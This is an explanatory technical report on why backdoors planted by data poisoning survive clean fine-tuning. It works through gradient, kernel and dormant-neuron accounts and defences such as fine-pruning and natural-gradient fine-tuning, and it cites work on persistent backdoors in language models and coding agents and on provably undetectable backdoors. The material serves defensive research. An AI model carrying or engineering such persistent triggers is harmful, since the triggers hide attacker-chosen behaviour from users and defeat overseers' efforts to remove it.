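# Why backdoors in neural networks survive training on clean data

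## What a backdoor is and what further training is expected to do to it

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned rule that produces an attacker-chosen output whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input, and leaves the network's other behaviour normal. An input that carries the trigger is a triggered input. Attackers usually plant the rule by giving a fraction of the training examples both the trigger and a false label, which the network learns to link. The rule often survives further training on clean data, meaning correctly labelled examples without the trigger, even though such training is an obvious way to try to make it fade. Researchers have offered several competing explanations for this.

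The standard image example is the traffic-sign detector in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). It sorted U.S. signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, and its trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. On clean signs, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on clean data. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

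That attack affected only stop signs. Later work often uses a broader rule, in which a small patch makes the model classify any sign as one target class. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, write the poisoned examples as pairs (PATCH(x), y_t), where x is any image whose true class differs from the target class y_t.

Text classifiers can be backdoored in the same way. For example, a backdoor could make a film review classifier label any review containing a particular rare word as positive, however scathing the rest of the review is.

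### Weights, gradients and fine-tuning

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds them up together with an offset called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. The most common choice in this literature is the ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative total and otherwise passes the total on unchanged:

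$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

A neuron is active on an input if its output for that input is above zero. The final layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. One step of gradient descent moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

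$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the gradient entry for a weight is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, that weight drops by 0.005. If the entry is zero, the step leaves the weight unchanged. Much of the argument about backdoors depends on which weights have gradient entries at or near zero during clean training.

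Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, and in this report it uses clean data unless stated otherwise. It normally uses a small learning rate and takes much less time than training from scratch. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) report in *Fine-Pruning* that their fine-tuning runs on the image network AlexNet finished within an hour, while training it from scratch can take more than six days. Fine-tuning is therefore practical for someone who has downloaded a suspicious network and has a modest number of clean images.

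*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) uses two losses to explain why fine-tuning is poorly suited to removing backdoors. The clean loss is the error on clean data with correct labels. The backdoor loss is the error on triggered inputs scored against the attacker's intended output, so it is low when the backdoor works. A defender wants a low clean loss and a high backdoor loss, but can't compute the backdoor loss without knowing the trigger. Fine-tuning therefore only reduces the clean loss, and any rise in the backdoor loss is a side effect.

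The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the network gives the attacker's output. The ASR is of little use without the clean accuracy, because damaging the network as a whole can also lower the ASR. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, also measures how often the network assigns triggered inputs to their true class. The two rates cannot add up to more than 100%, but they can add up to less, because a network that no longer classifies a patched stop sign as "speed limit" may still not classify it as "stop".

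### Why survival is surprising

Neural networks often lose skills when they are trained on something else. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) explains that training on task B changes weights that task A needs, so performance on A collapses. The paper demonstrates this with images of handwritten digits. Each new task shuffled the pixels of every image in a different fixed order, which made the tasks equally difficult but required a new solution for each. Under plain gradient descent, training on a new shuffle reduced performance on the earlier ones, and the loss grew with more training. Mixing the old data back in prevents this.

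The problem persists in larger models. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning of language models sharply reduces their performance on old tasks.

In a backdoored network, the trigger rule is task A. Clean data contain no triggered examples, so fine-tuning on them no longer trains the rule, and the network should gradually forget it. Wei and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They planted backdoors in an 18-layer image classifier with four different attacks, then fine-tuned it on all the clean data they had, so that a shortage of data couldn't explain the result. The clean loss fell, but the backdoor loss stayed low for all but the simple patch attack from *BadNets*.

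In a more recent study of robot control, *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), 5,000 steps of clean fine-tuning lowered the success rate on triggered episodes only from 86.4% to 73.4%. The success rate on clean episodes also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so some of the drop on triggered episodes probably happened because the robot got slightly worse overall.

The original *BadNets* retraining experiment is weaker evidence for backdoor persistence than it looks. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored U.S. sign network on five classes of Swedish signs. The trigger still reduced accuracy, from 74.9% on clean signs to 61.6% on triggered ones, while a network without the backdoor fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. But the retraining replaced only the last three layers and froze the earlier ones, so it could not change the weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger.

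Further training does not always cause much forgetting. A survey table in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) includes work in which some models degrade sharply while others barely change. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when large pretrained robot models learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning (training from rewards). The comparison with task A and task B is also inexact. The digit experiments forced a network to learn something new, which takes large changes to the weights, while clean fine-tuning usually repeats a task that the network already performs well.

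One measurement suggests that this difference matters a lot. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested a small language model with a backdoor in a sentiment task. After further training on programming and mathematics, the model had 81% sentiment accuracy and an ASR of 67%. When the training mix also included clean sentiment data, accuracy recovered to 87.79% and the ASR to 100%. The added data did not contain the trigger, so training on the clean task was enough to keep the backdoor working. This result comes from one model and an attack built for persistence, so it is only a hint about the mechanism.

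### Backdoors that do fade

Survival is far from universal, and any explanation that predicts it everywhere is already wrong. In fact there is a simple setting where theory predicts that the backdoor must go. Li and colleagues analyse losses that are strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with at least a fixed amount of upward curvature in every direction. A bowl has a single lowest point, and gradient descent with suitable steps reaches it from any start, so the poisoned starting weights eventually stop mattering. Let α be the fraction of poisoned training data. Their theorem puts the number of steps needed to come within ε of the clean minimum at

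$$\frac{\alpha \gamma_p}{\epsilon\,(\alpha\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_b)}$$

where σ_b and σ_p are the minimum curvatures of the clean and poisoned losses, and γ_p limits how sharply the poisoned loss can curve. When the two minimum curvatures are equal, twice the poison takes twice the steps.

Real networks violate this assumption. Their losses have many minima, so the result of training depends on the starting point. Strong convexity also requires the clean loss to respond to every change in the weights, including changes that only affect triggered inputs. In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues put the trigger in a corner that is dark in every clean image. In a plain linear classifier with dark pixels coded as zero, the weight on such a pixel could take any value without affecting the clean loss, so minimizing that loss would not push the weight away from the value the backdoor gave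 it.

Li and colleagues nevertheless saw backdoors fade in real networks. They started with an ASR of at least 99% for three attacks on two image datasets, then updated the networks over 15 rounds while the data drifted, for example by rotating the digits another 4° each round. The ASR declined for all three attacks, and normal accuracy held steady. Drifting data keep producing new errors to correct, which ordinary clean fine-tuning may not. The training also used weight decay, which shrinks weights regardless of the data, so the clean examples may not have caused all of the decline.

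The learning rate also makes a large difference. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that a large rate helps considerably to remove backdoors from image classifiers, while a small one preserves accuracy. For text, *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) tested a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT, which is usually fine-tuned at rates from 0.00002 to 0.00005. Every backdoor worked at 0.00002. At 0.00005 they were starting to weaken, and at 0.00007 two of the older attacks flipped fewer than half of the labels, so those two survived fine-tuning only within a fairly narrow range of rates.

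How well the network fits the clean data before fine-tuning may also matter. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed a network's internal activity much more after 10% poisoning than after 5%, and weakened the backdoor more. Before fine-tuning, the more heavily poisoned network got 92% of the fine-tuning examples right, compared with 99% for the other, so it had more errors to correct. In the convex theorem, by contrast, more poison means slower removal. The detailed comparison covers only one attack at two poisoning levels, but it suggests that intuitions from convex problems may not carry over to networks.

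In distillation, a new "student" network learns to copy the outputs of an old "teacher". In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), teachers with conventional backdoors had a near-perfect ASR, but students that copied them on clean images had an ASR close to zero. The student does not start from the teacher's backdoored weights, and the teacher's answers on clean images did not pass the backdoor on. This suggests that a conventional backdoor persists in the inherited weights. Plain fine-tuning gives mixed results. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it eliminated one backdoor, nearly halved the success of another and barely affected a third.

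### Three questions that need separate answers

Discussions of persistence often run together three different questions.

An attacker can plant a backdoor without harming accuracy on ordinary tests because those tests contain no triggered inputs and a large network has capacity to spare for the extra rule. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their sign network that were active only when the trigger was present. This shows that one set of weights can both classify clean inputs accurately and implement the backdoor. It does not show what further training will do to those weights, and the same kind of patch backdoor was the one that faded in the experiment by Wei and colleagues.

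Most of the disagreement is about why updates on clean data leave the backdoor intact, which depends on how training changes the weights.

A network may still contain a backdoor after purification, meaning any procedure that tries to remove the backdoor while keeping normal accuracy. A low attack success rate (ASR) shows only that the original trigger has stopped working. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) argues that backdoor features can remain after the ASR has dropped. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) found that slightly altered triggers could reactivate backdoors in defended models.

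Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the most telling comparison in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They briefly retrained purified networks on data that included a few poisoned examples, and the ASR rose above 80% in most cases. The same retraining had much less effect on networks that had never held a backdoor, which suggests that the purified networks had not simply learned the rule from scratch. The result also casts some doubt on the cases of fading above, because the ASR can fall whether a backdoor is erased or only disconnected.

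The main candidate explanations are aimed mostly at the second question, and several of them could be true at once:

- The network already fits the clean data, so clean examples produce almost no gradient and fine-tuning hardly moves the weights.
- The neurons that carry the trigger's signal output zero on clean data, and gradient descent does not update the weights feeding into such neurons.
- The trigger's features lie outside the clean data, so updates computed from clean inputs barely affect the response to the trigger.
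- The gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss are perpendicular, so a small step that lowers the clean loss leaves the backdoor loss roughly unchanged.
- The backdoor loss is flat around the trained weights, so fine-tuning can move them some distance without breaking the backdoor.
- A connected region of weight space has both low clean loss and low backdoor loss, and fine-tuning starts and ends inside it.

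## How one clean training step changes the response to a trigger

Nearly all of these explanations are claims about how much a gradient step on clean data changes the network's response to a triggered input. A few lines of calculus give an approximate formula for this change.

Write L_c for the clean loss, L_b for the backdoor loss, and g_c and g_b for their gradients at the current weights. A clean step with learning rate η moves the weights by −ηg_c. For a small move, any loss changes by roughly its own gradient times the move, so

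$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) - L_b(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

The dot denotes the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to study coding agents, but the formula is not specific to language models.

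If a network has two weights, a clean gradient of (0.5, 0) and a backdoor gradient of (−0.4, 2), the inner product of the gradients is −0.2, so a clean training step at a learning rate of 0.01 raises the backdoor loss by 0.002. The backdoor depends far more on the second weight than on the first, but the step doesn't change the second weight because the clean gradient is zero there. If the −0.4 were +0.4, the step would strengthen the backdoor by lowering its loss by 0.002.

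### What each clean example contributes

The clean gradient is a sum over examples, and splitting it up shows where a zero can come from. Suppose the network has a single output f(x). By the chain rule, the loss gradient on clean example x_i is r_i∇f(x_i), where the residual r_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. One step on the summed loss moves the weights by −η times the sum of these terms. The output on a triggered input x′ then changes by ∇f(x′) times that move:

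$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta \sum_i K(x', x_i)\, r_i, \qquad K(x', x_i) = \nabla f(x') \cdot \nabla f(x_i)$$

K is the tangent kernel, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a tiny weight update. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) derives the same relation for training in continuous time. Because a classifier has one score per class, its residual is a list and its kernel is a small matrix, but the formula has the same form.

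*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates the kernel's effect with a digit experiment. One deliberately large training step on an image of a "4" raised the probability that the network would classify a "9" as a "4", but hardly changed its prediction for a "0". This happened because the network's gradients on a 4 overlap with those on a 9 but overlap very little with those on a 0. Similarly, how much a training step on ordinary signs changes the response to a stop sign with a Post-it depends on how far the network's gradients on the two overlap.

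A clean training step barely changes the response to the trigger if the residuals are near zero, meaning that the network already fits the clean data. The step also has little effect if the kernel values are near zero, even when the network makes large errors on clean data.

Contributions from different clean examples can also cancel. For example, a clean stop sign to which the network assigns a 30% probability of being a speed-limit sign has a residual of +0.3 on the "speed limit" score, and a clean speed-limit sign that it recognizes with 70% confidence has a residual of −0.3. If both have a kernel value of 2 with a triggered stop sign, they contribute +0.6 and −0.6, so the step changes the weights without changing the triggered sign's "speed limit" score. At an exact minimum of the clean loss, the contributions cancel completely for every input, triggered or not, even if some clean examples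 still have large residuals.

The gradient of the backdoor loss also contains its own residual. If the network gives the attacker's class 99.9% probability, that residual has a size of only 0.001, and the loss barely responds to changes in the scores. With two classes, 99.9% corresponds to a gap of about 6.9 between the scores. Clean training could cut the gap to 3, and the attacker's class would still get 95%. ASR can therefore stay at 100% while the backdoor weakens considerably. A strongly planted backdoor starts with a larger gap, so clean training must shrink it more before the attack fails. This is consistent with Zhan and colleagues' finding that stronger backdoors survived better in their agents.

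### When clean training strengthens the backdoor

A positive inner product means a clean step strengthens the backdoor. This could happen if the trigger pathway runs through weights that the network also uses to recognize the target class. Training on clean speed-limit signs raises the speed-limit score on similar inputs, including the triggered stop sign when the kernel value is positive.

For an ordinary poisoning attack there is a reason to expect the opposite, at least at the start. With a poisoned fraction α, the attacker's training minimizes (1−α)L_c + αL_b. At a minimum the gradient of this mixture is zero, which gives

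$$g_b = -\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\, g_c$$

At an exact minimum, the two gradients point in opposite directions or are both zero, so the first step on the same clean data either weakens the backdoor or leaves it unchanged. Real training stops short of an exact minimum, and a defender usually has different clean data, so in practice the first step can also strengthen the backdoor. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, assume instead that clean training moves the weights at right angles to the output gradients on triggered inputs, so the first-order change in those outputs is zero.

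Zhan and colleagues measured a negative inner product between the two gradients in three coding models with ordinary backdoors. After they trained the models further to make the backdoor persist, the inner product became slightly positive in all three. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* describes an attack that also selects its trigger so that the two gradients align, and its ASR climbed back to 100% when clean sentiment data was added to the training mix. So clean training can reinforce a backdoor, but the evidence comes from attacks designed to make that happen.

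### How little familiar data push

The simplest explanation for a backdoor's survival is that the network already fits the clean data, so the residuals are small. Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Its residual on the correct class's score is that probability minus one, so an example classified correctly with 99.9% confidence has a residual of size 0.001, and one at 70% has a residual of size 0.3. If their kernel values are equal, one example at 70% changes the triggered output as much as 300 examples at 99.9%. Data from a new task should therefore disturb a backdoor much more than data the network has already learned.

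Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, make this argument directly: a well-trained network has a small clean loss, so fine-tuning has little impact on its weights and little impact on the backdoor. They also extend it from a single step to a whole training run, on the assumption that the kernel stays fixed. Let X be the set of clean examples and r̃ the list of gaps between their labels and the network's initial outputs. After training, the output on x′ has changed by

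$$\Delta f(x') \approx K(x', X)\,\big[K(X, X) + \lambda I\big]^{-1}\, \tilde{r}$$

where λ is a small constant that stabilizes the calculation and I is the identity matrix. The change is proportional to r̃. Their measure of forgetting is the square of the change, so halving all the gaps cuts forgetting to a quarter.

To test this, they enlarged the residuals by mislabeling clean images. They first trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes, with a trigger in 2,500 of them. The network reached 92% accuracy and an ASR of 99%. They then trained it for one pass over 1,000 clean images, and repeated this ten times from the same starting point, giving random wrong labels to 100 of the images, then 200, and so on up to all 1,000. As the share of wrong labels grew, accuracy and ASR both fell to almost zero, with the ASR falling slightly faster.

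The training used no triggered images, so large errors on clean images alone can wreck a backdoor. But wrong labels also change what the examples teach, and a network that can no longer classify anything has hardly been purified. Zhu and colleagues found better evidence by retraining such networks on correct labels, which restored their accuracy but mostly not the backdoor. With clean data amounting to 0.1% of the training set, the gap between accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) was around 90% of the original accuracy, compared with 50% to just over 70% for three rival defences.

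Their theoretical explanation of this recovery is less convincing. They argue that relearning doesn't revive the backdoor because triggered and clean inputs have little kernel similarity. But the images with wrong labels were also clean inputs, so low similarity should have kept training on them from weakening the backdoor in the first place. It seems more likely that the similarity is substantial at both stages, and that training on correct labels moves the predictions for both triggered and clean images towards their true classes.

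The comparison between old and new data also fits the explanation, though the experiments differ in other ways. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on a clean version of its own training set, and a backdoor that blends a faint pattern into the whole image still had an ASR of 97.8% after 100 epochs (passes through the data). When a network trained on a 100-class dataset was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the ASR of a patch backdoor fell from 94.5% to 37.8% in one epoch and to 22.1% after 100. The two experiments used different attacks, and the move to a new task also replaced the final layer, which removed the attacker's original target class, so some of the drop would have happened regardless of the residuals.

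A network that fits its own training data may not fit the other images a defender often has. A network with 93% accuracy on new images gets 70 out of 1,000 wrong, and on each of those it gives the correct class a probability of at most 50%, so their residuals add up to at least 35. If it gives the correct class 99.9% on each of the other 930, their residuals add up to 0.93. The 70 mistakes would then supply almost all of the push until the network has fitted them too. Small residuals can therefore explain why a backdoor survives fine-tuning on the original data, but they are a weaker explanation when the defender uses new data.

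### Large steps

The first-order formula holds only for small steps. The next term in the expansion involves the backdoor loss's matrix of second derivatives, H_b, which describes how the loss curves:

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_c^{\top} H_b\, g_c$$

A tenfold increase in the learning rate multiplies the first-order term by 10 and the second-order term by 100. Wei and colleagues consider weights that start at a minimum of the backdoor loss, where the first-order term is zero and the loss grows with the square of the distance moved. They checked this by continuing in a straight line beyond the fine-tuned weights, up to twice the original distance. The backdoor loss rose substantially, with little harm to the clean loss.

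In practice, each step uses a small random batch, whose gradient differs from the full clean gradient. These differences average out in the first-order term but not in the second-order term, so they tend to raise the backdoor loss where it curves upwards. A network that fits all of its data has very little of this noise, because each example's gradient is proportional to its residual.

Experiments consistently show that larger learning rates remove backdoors faster. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, the ASR stayed high through 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001 and faded gradually over the same period at 0.001, while a rate of 0.1 removed the backdoor within one epoch. But 100 epochs at 0.001 and one epoch at 0.1 have the same product of learning rate and number of epochs, so much of the effect could come from the weights moving further, which many small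 steps would also achieve.

However, *BaDExpert* (2023), which describes a method for detecting triggered inputs, reports that clean fine-tuning worked best at learning rates so large that clean accuracy first collapsed to about 0% and then recovered. The first-order formula no longer applies in such a collapse, since a small enough step along the clean gradient always lowers the clean loss. The collapse also creates large residuals on almost every clean image, and these drive strong updates as the network relearns its task. A large learning rate therefore has much the same effect as the random labels in *Selective Amnesia*.

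Whether a learning rate counts as large depends heavily on the network. The starting rates in *BaDExpert* ranged from 0.2 for two CIFAR-10 models down to 0.00001 for a 101-layer network on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) also found that the attack success rate dropped significantly as the learning rate grew, in tests of BERT on three text tasks. The most resistant attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* survived until the learning rate was too high for fine-tuning to converge.

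A learning rate high enough to remove a backdoor can also reduce clean accuracy, especially when data are scarce. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) varied the learning rate in the fine-tuning stage of its defence, using 5% of the clean data. A rate of 0.001 gave the best clean accuracy but failed against two strong attacks, 0.1 badly damaged accuracy, and 0.01 was the best compromise. The defence does more than fine-tune, so these figures don't isolate the learning rate's effect on ordinary fine-tuning.

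One way around the trade-off is to vary the learning rate during training. The "super-fine-tuning" schedule in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* repeatedly raises the rate from 0.0003 to 0.1 and lowers it again, then uses a much lower peak for the remaining epochs. With the full clean dataset, it cut the ASR of the blended backdoor to about 8% and kept 93.7% accuracy. With a tenth of the data, a peak of 0.1 left the ASR of the same type of backdoor at 98.8% on a 100-class dataset, and raising the peak to 0.3 reduced it to 0.4%. In the bowl-shaped problems that Li and colleagues analysed, the fastest schedule also starts with large steps, but then shrinks them in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number.

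The kernel also changes during training. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) explains that it stays almost constant only in very wide networks trained at very small learning rates. The formula can be reapplied at every step, but a kernel measured before fine-tuning may not accurately predict what happens 10,000 steps later. Ren makes the weaker assumption that the ranking of how strongly examples influence each other stays fairly stable.

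### Weight decay, Adam and natural gradient

With weight decay, each step also multiplies the old weights by a factor slightly below one:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\, g_c$$

Weight decay, whose strength is λ, is the one common part of training that changes a weight with a clean gradient of exactly zero, but it acts very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, each step multiplies the weight by 0.999995. The weight loses about 5% of its size after 10,000 steps and takes roughly 139,000 steps to halve. If the trigger's signal passes through three layers of such weights, it is about 14% weaker after 10,000 steps.

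Even that may overstate the effect of weight decay. Wei and colleagues note, in designing their defence, that scaling a whole layer of weights up or down has little effect on which class the network predicts. For decay to break a backdoor, the weights that carry the trigger's effect have to shrink relative to the weights that clean training keeps restoring. Weight decay alone is unlikely to weaken a backdoor much in a short fine-tuning run at a small learning rate.

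The optimizer Adam is a more serious problem for the small-residual explanation. It keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and updates the weight by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient holds steady at 0.0001, then m is 0.0001 and the square root of v is also 0.0001, so the ratio is about one. At a rate of 0.001 the weight moves by 0.001 per step, where plain gradient descent would move it by 0.0000001. Dividing every residual by 300 would hardly change Adam's steps, provided the gradients stay well above ε. Gradients that keep changing sign give smaller steps, because they cancel in m but not in v.

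Adam also changes the direction of the step, so a clean step can change the backdoor loss even when the clean and backdoor gradients are perpendicular. Suppose the clean gradient is (0.1, −0.01) and the backdoor gradient is (1, 10). Their inner product is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so a plain gradient descent step on clean data leaves the backdoor loss unchanged to first order. If these gradients stay constant, Adam moves both weights by the same amount in opposite directions, and at a learning rate of 0.001 the backdoor loss rises by about 0.009.

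How much the optimizer can matter is clear from an experiment by Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each combination of weights affects the network's predicted probabilities. It therefore takes larger steps in directions that barely affect those predictions. Using clean data equal to about 1% of the training set, they fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks with four different backdoors:

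| What they trained | ASR afterwards | Clean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original networks) | 100% | 90–94% |
| Last layer, ordinary gradient descent | 94–98% | 87–93% |
| Last layer, natural gradient | 0.4–2.6% | 84–91% |
| Whole network, ordinary gradient descent | 4–5% | 82–89% |

The methods in the two last-layer rows started from the same networks, so small initial residuals can't explain why only one worked. The comparison is imperfect because the natural-gradient version also penalized changes to weights that matter to clean data. That penalty should have protected clean accuracy, but it is hard to see why it would remove a backdoor.

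For the last layer, the kernel is the inner product of the activations entering the layer on the two inputs, plus one if the layer has a bias. When these activations come from a ReLU, they are never negative, so the inner product is zero only if no neuron is active on both inputs. Natural gradient and Adam can both amplify a small overlap, but neither can change a weight whose gradient is exactly zero on every clean example. Such a weight keeps the value it had after the attacker's training, except that weight decay slowly shrinks it.

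## Neurons that stay inactive on clean data

The oldest explanation for a backdoor's survival, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018, is that its weights have a gradient of exactly zero on clean data. In their account, the attacker trains the backdoor into the network's spare neurons. These neurons are dormant on clean data, meaning their output is zero or nearly zero. A ReLU neuron with an output of zero passes no gradient to its incoming or outgoing weights, so clean fine-tuning leaves the backdoor unchanged.

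The claim about gradients is simple calculus. The rest depends on how trained networks actually behave, and several experiments contradict it.

### A backdoor made of one neuron

A network with two inputs is enough to show the argument at work:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4x_2 - 2)$$

The sign of f is the predicted class. The input x₁ is the normal feature, which is +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. The input x₂ is 0 on clean data and 1 when the trigger is present. On a clean positive example, the neuron's total is −2, the ReLU turns this into 0, and the output is 2. With the trigger, the total is +2, the neuron subtracts 10 from the output, and the output becomes −8. A triggered negative example gives −12, so the network assigns every triggered input to the negative class.

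Call the weights u = 2, v = −5 and w = 4 and the bias b = −2, so that f = u·x₁ + v·ReLU(z) with z = w·x₂ + b. With r as the residual, the gradients of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = r\,x_1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = r\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = r\,v\,x_2\,\mathbf{1}[z>0], \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = r\,v\,\mathbf{1}[z>0]$$

The slope of the ReLU, 1[z>0], is one when z is positive and zero when z is negative. On every clean input, z = −2. The outgoing weight v gets no gradient because it multiplies an output of zero, and w and b get none because the slope is zero. Under plain gradient descent without weight decay, a clean step therefore can't change v, w or b, however large the residuals or the learning rate. So z is still −2 on clean inputs at the next step and every later one.

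Clean training can still change u. If the target for the clean positive example is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, the residual is 2 − 3 = −1. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 then raises u to 2.1, which moves the clean output from 2 to 2.1 and the triggered output from −8 to −7.9. u would have to rise above 10 to defeat the trigger this way.

### Networks built so that clean gradients vanish

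*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor whose trigger is a valid digital signature hidden in the input. Only someone with a secret key can feasibly produce such a signature, so clean data will almost never contain one. Part of the network checks for the signature and computes a negative value when it is missing or invalid. If this part ends in a ReLU or a threshold, it then outputs exactly zero, and the loss has zero gradient with respect to the weights inside it, as in the two-input network.

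They also prove a much more general theorem. They call a network persistent for a given loss if the gradient of that loss at the network's weights is zero. They show that for any network N, there is a network N′ that computes the same output on every input and is persistent for every loss. N′ is one layer deeper than N and larger by only a constant factor.

The proof uses three copies of N and a majority vote. Changing one weight in one copy can alter that copy's output, but the other two copies outvote it. The final output stays the same, so its derivative with respect to that weight is zero. Small changes to the weights of the vote itself don't affect the output either. The three copies always agree, so their outputs add up to either 0 or 3, and the vote's threshold of 1.5 could be anywhere between those numbers without changing the result. Every derivative is therefore zero, and gradient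 descent never changes any weight.

The theorem establishes that perfectly persistent backdoors exist, but it doesn't show that training on poisoned data produces anything similar. The proof relies on threshold gates, which output only 0 or 1. These gates have zero slope almost everywhere even without the extra copies, so people don't normally train networks of them by gradient descent. N′ also can't learn anything else from fine-tuning, so a defender would see that the clean loss hadn't changed. A dormant neuron, by contrast, protects only the backdoor and lets the rest of the network train normally. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far their hardest-to-detect backdoors, which are hidden even from someone who can inspect the weights, could persist under gradient descent.

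### Neurons that are almost dormant

A backdoor neuron's output on clean data may be small but not exactly zero. Liu and colleagues write that such neurons have gradients "close to 0" because clean data do not activate them. Whether the gradients are actually that small depends on why the output is small.

Suppose the neuron in the two-input network uses a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by 0.01 where a plain ReLU sets them to zero. On the clean positive example, its output is −0.02, which raises the network's output to 2.1. With a target of 3.1, the residual is again −1. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 moves v from −5 to −5.002 and b from −2 to −2.005, while w stays at 4 because x₂ is zero. On a triggered input, the neuron contributes −5.002 × 1.995 = −9.979, compared with −10 before. Training until the network fits the clean example perfectly would weaken this contribution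 by only about 2% in total, leaving the backdoor almost intact.

A plain ReLU that is barely active behaves very differently. Suppose one clean positive image has a fairly bright spot where the trigger would go, so x₂ = 0.51. The neuron's total and output are both 0.04. The outgoing weight v gets a tiny gradient because it multiplies 0.04. But an active ReLU has a slope of one even when its output is small, so w and b get their full gradients. With a residual of −1 and the same learning rate, w falls from 4 to 3.745 and b from −2 to −2.5. In a single step, the neuron's contribution on a triggered input shrinks from −10 to −6.22.

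That step also makes the neuron dormant on the clean image, where its total is now −0.59, so more training on the same image won't weaken the backdoor further. If the residual had been positive, the step would have strengthened the backdoor.

Researchers usually measure a neuron's average activation on clean data, which doesn't capture these differences. A neuron that outputs 0.01 on every image has the same average as one that outputs 1 on every hundredth image and zero on the rest. But the first neuron's incoming weights can receive a gradient from every image, while the second's can receive one from only 1% of them. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU that has a slope of about −0.09 for an input of −2, so their neurons are rarely dormant in the strict sense.

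### The fine-pruning experiments

Liu and colleagues tested three backdoored networks. A face-recognition network classified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A spoken-digit recognition network classified each digit as the next one up when the recording contained a certain noise pattern. The third network was a traffic-sign detector with the Post-it trigger from *BadNets*. This attack had no fixed target class, so its ASR is the fraction of clean accuracy that the trigger removes.

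To test whether the backdoors relied on dormant neurons, they ran clean data through each network and ranked the neurons in its last convolutional layer by average activation. (A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and a "neuron" here means one whole filter.) They then removed, or pruned, the neurons, starting with the least active. The ASR fell sharply once they had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. When they stopped at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

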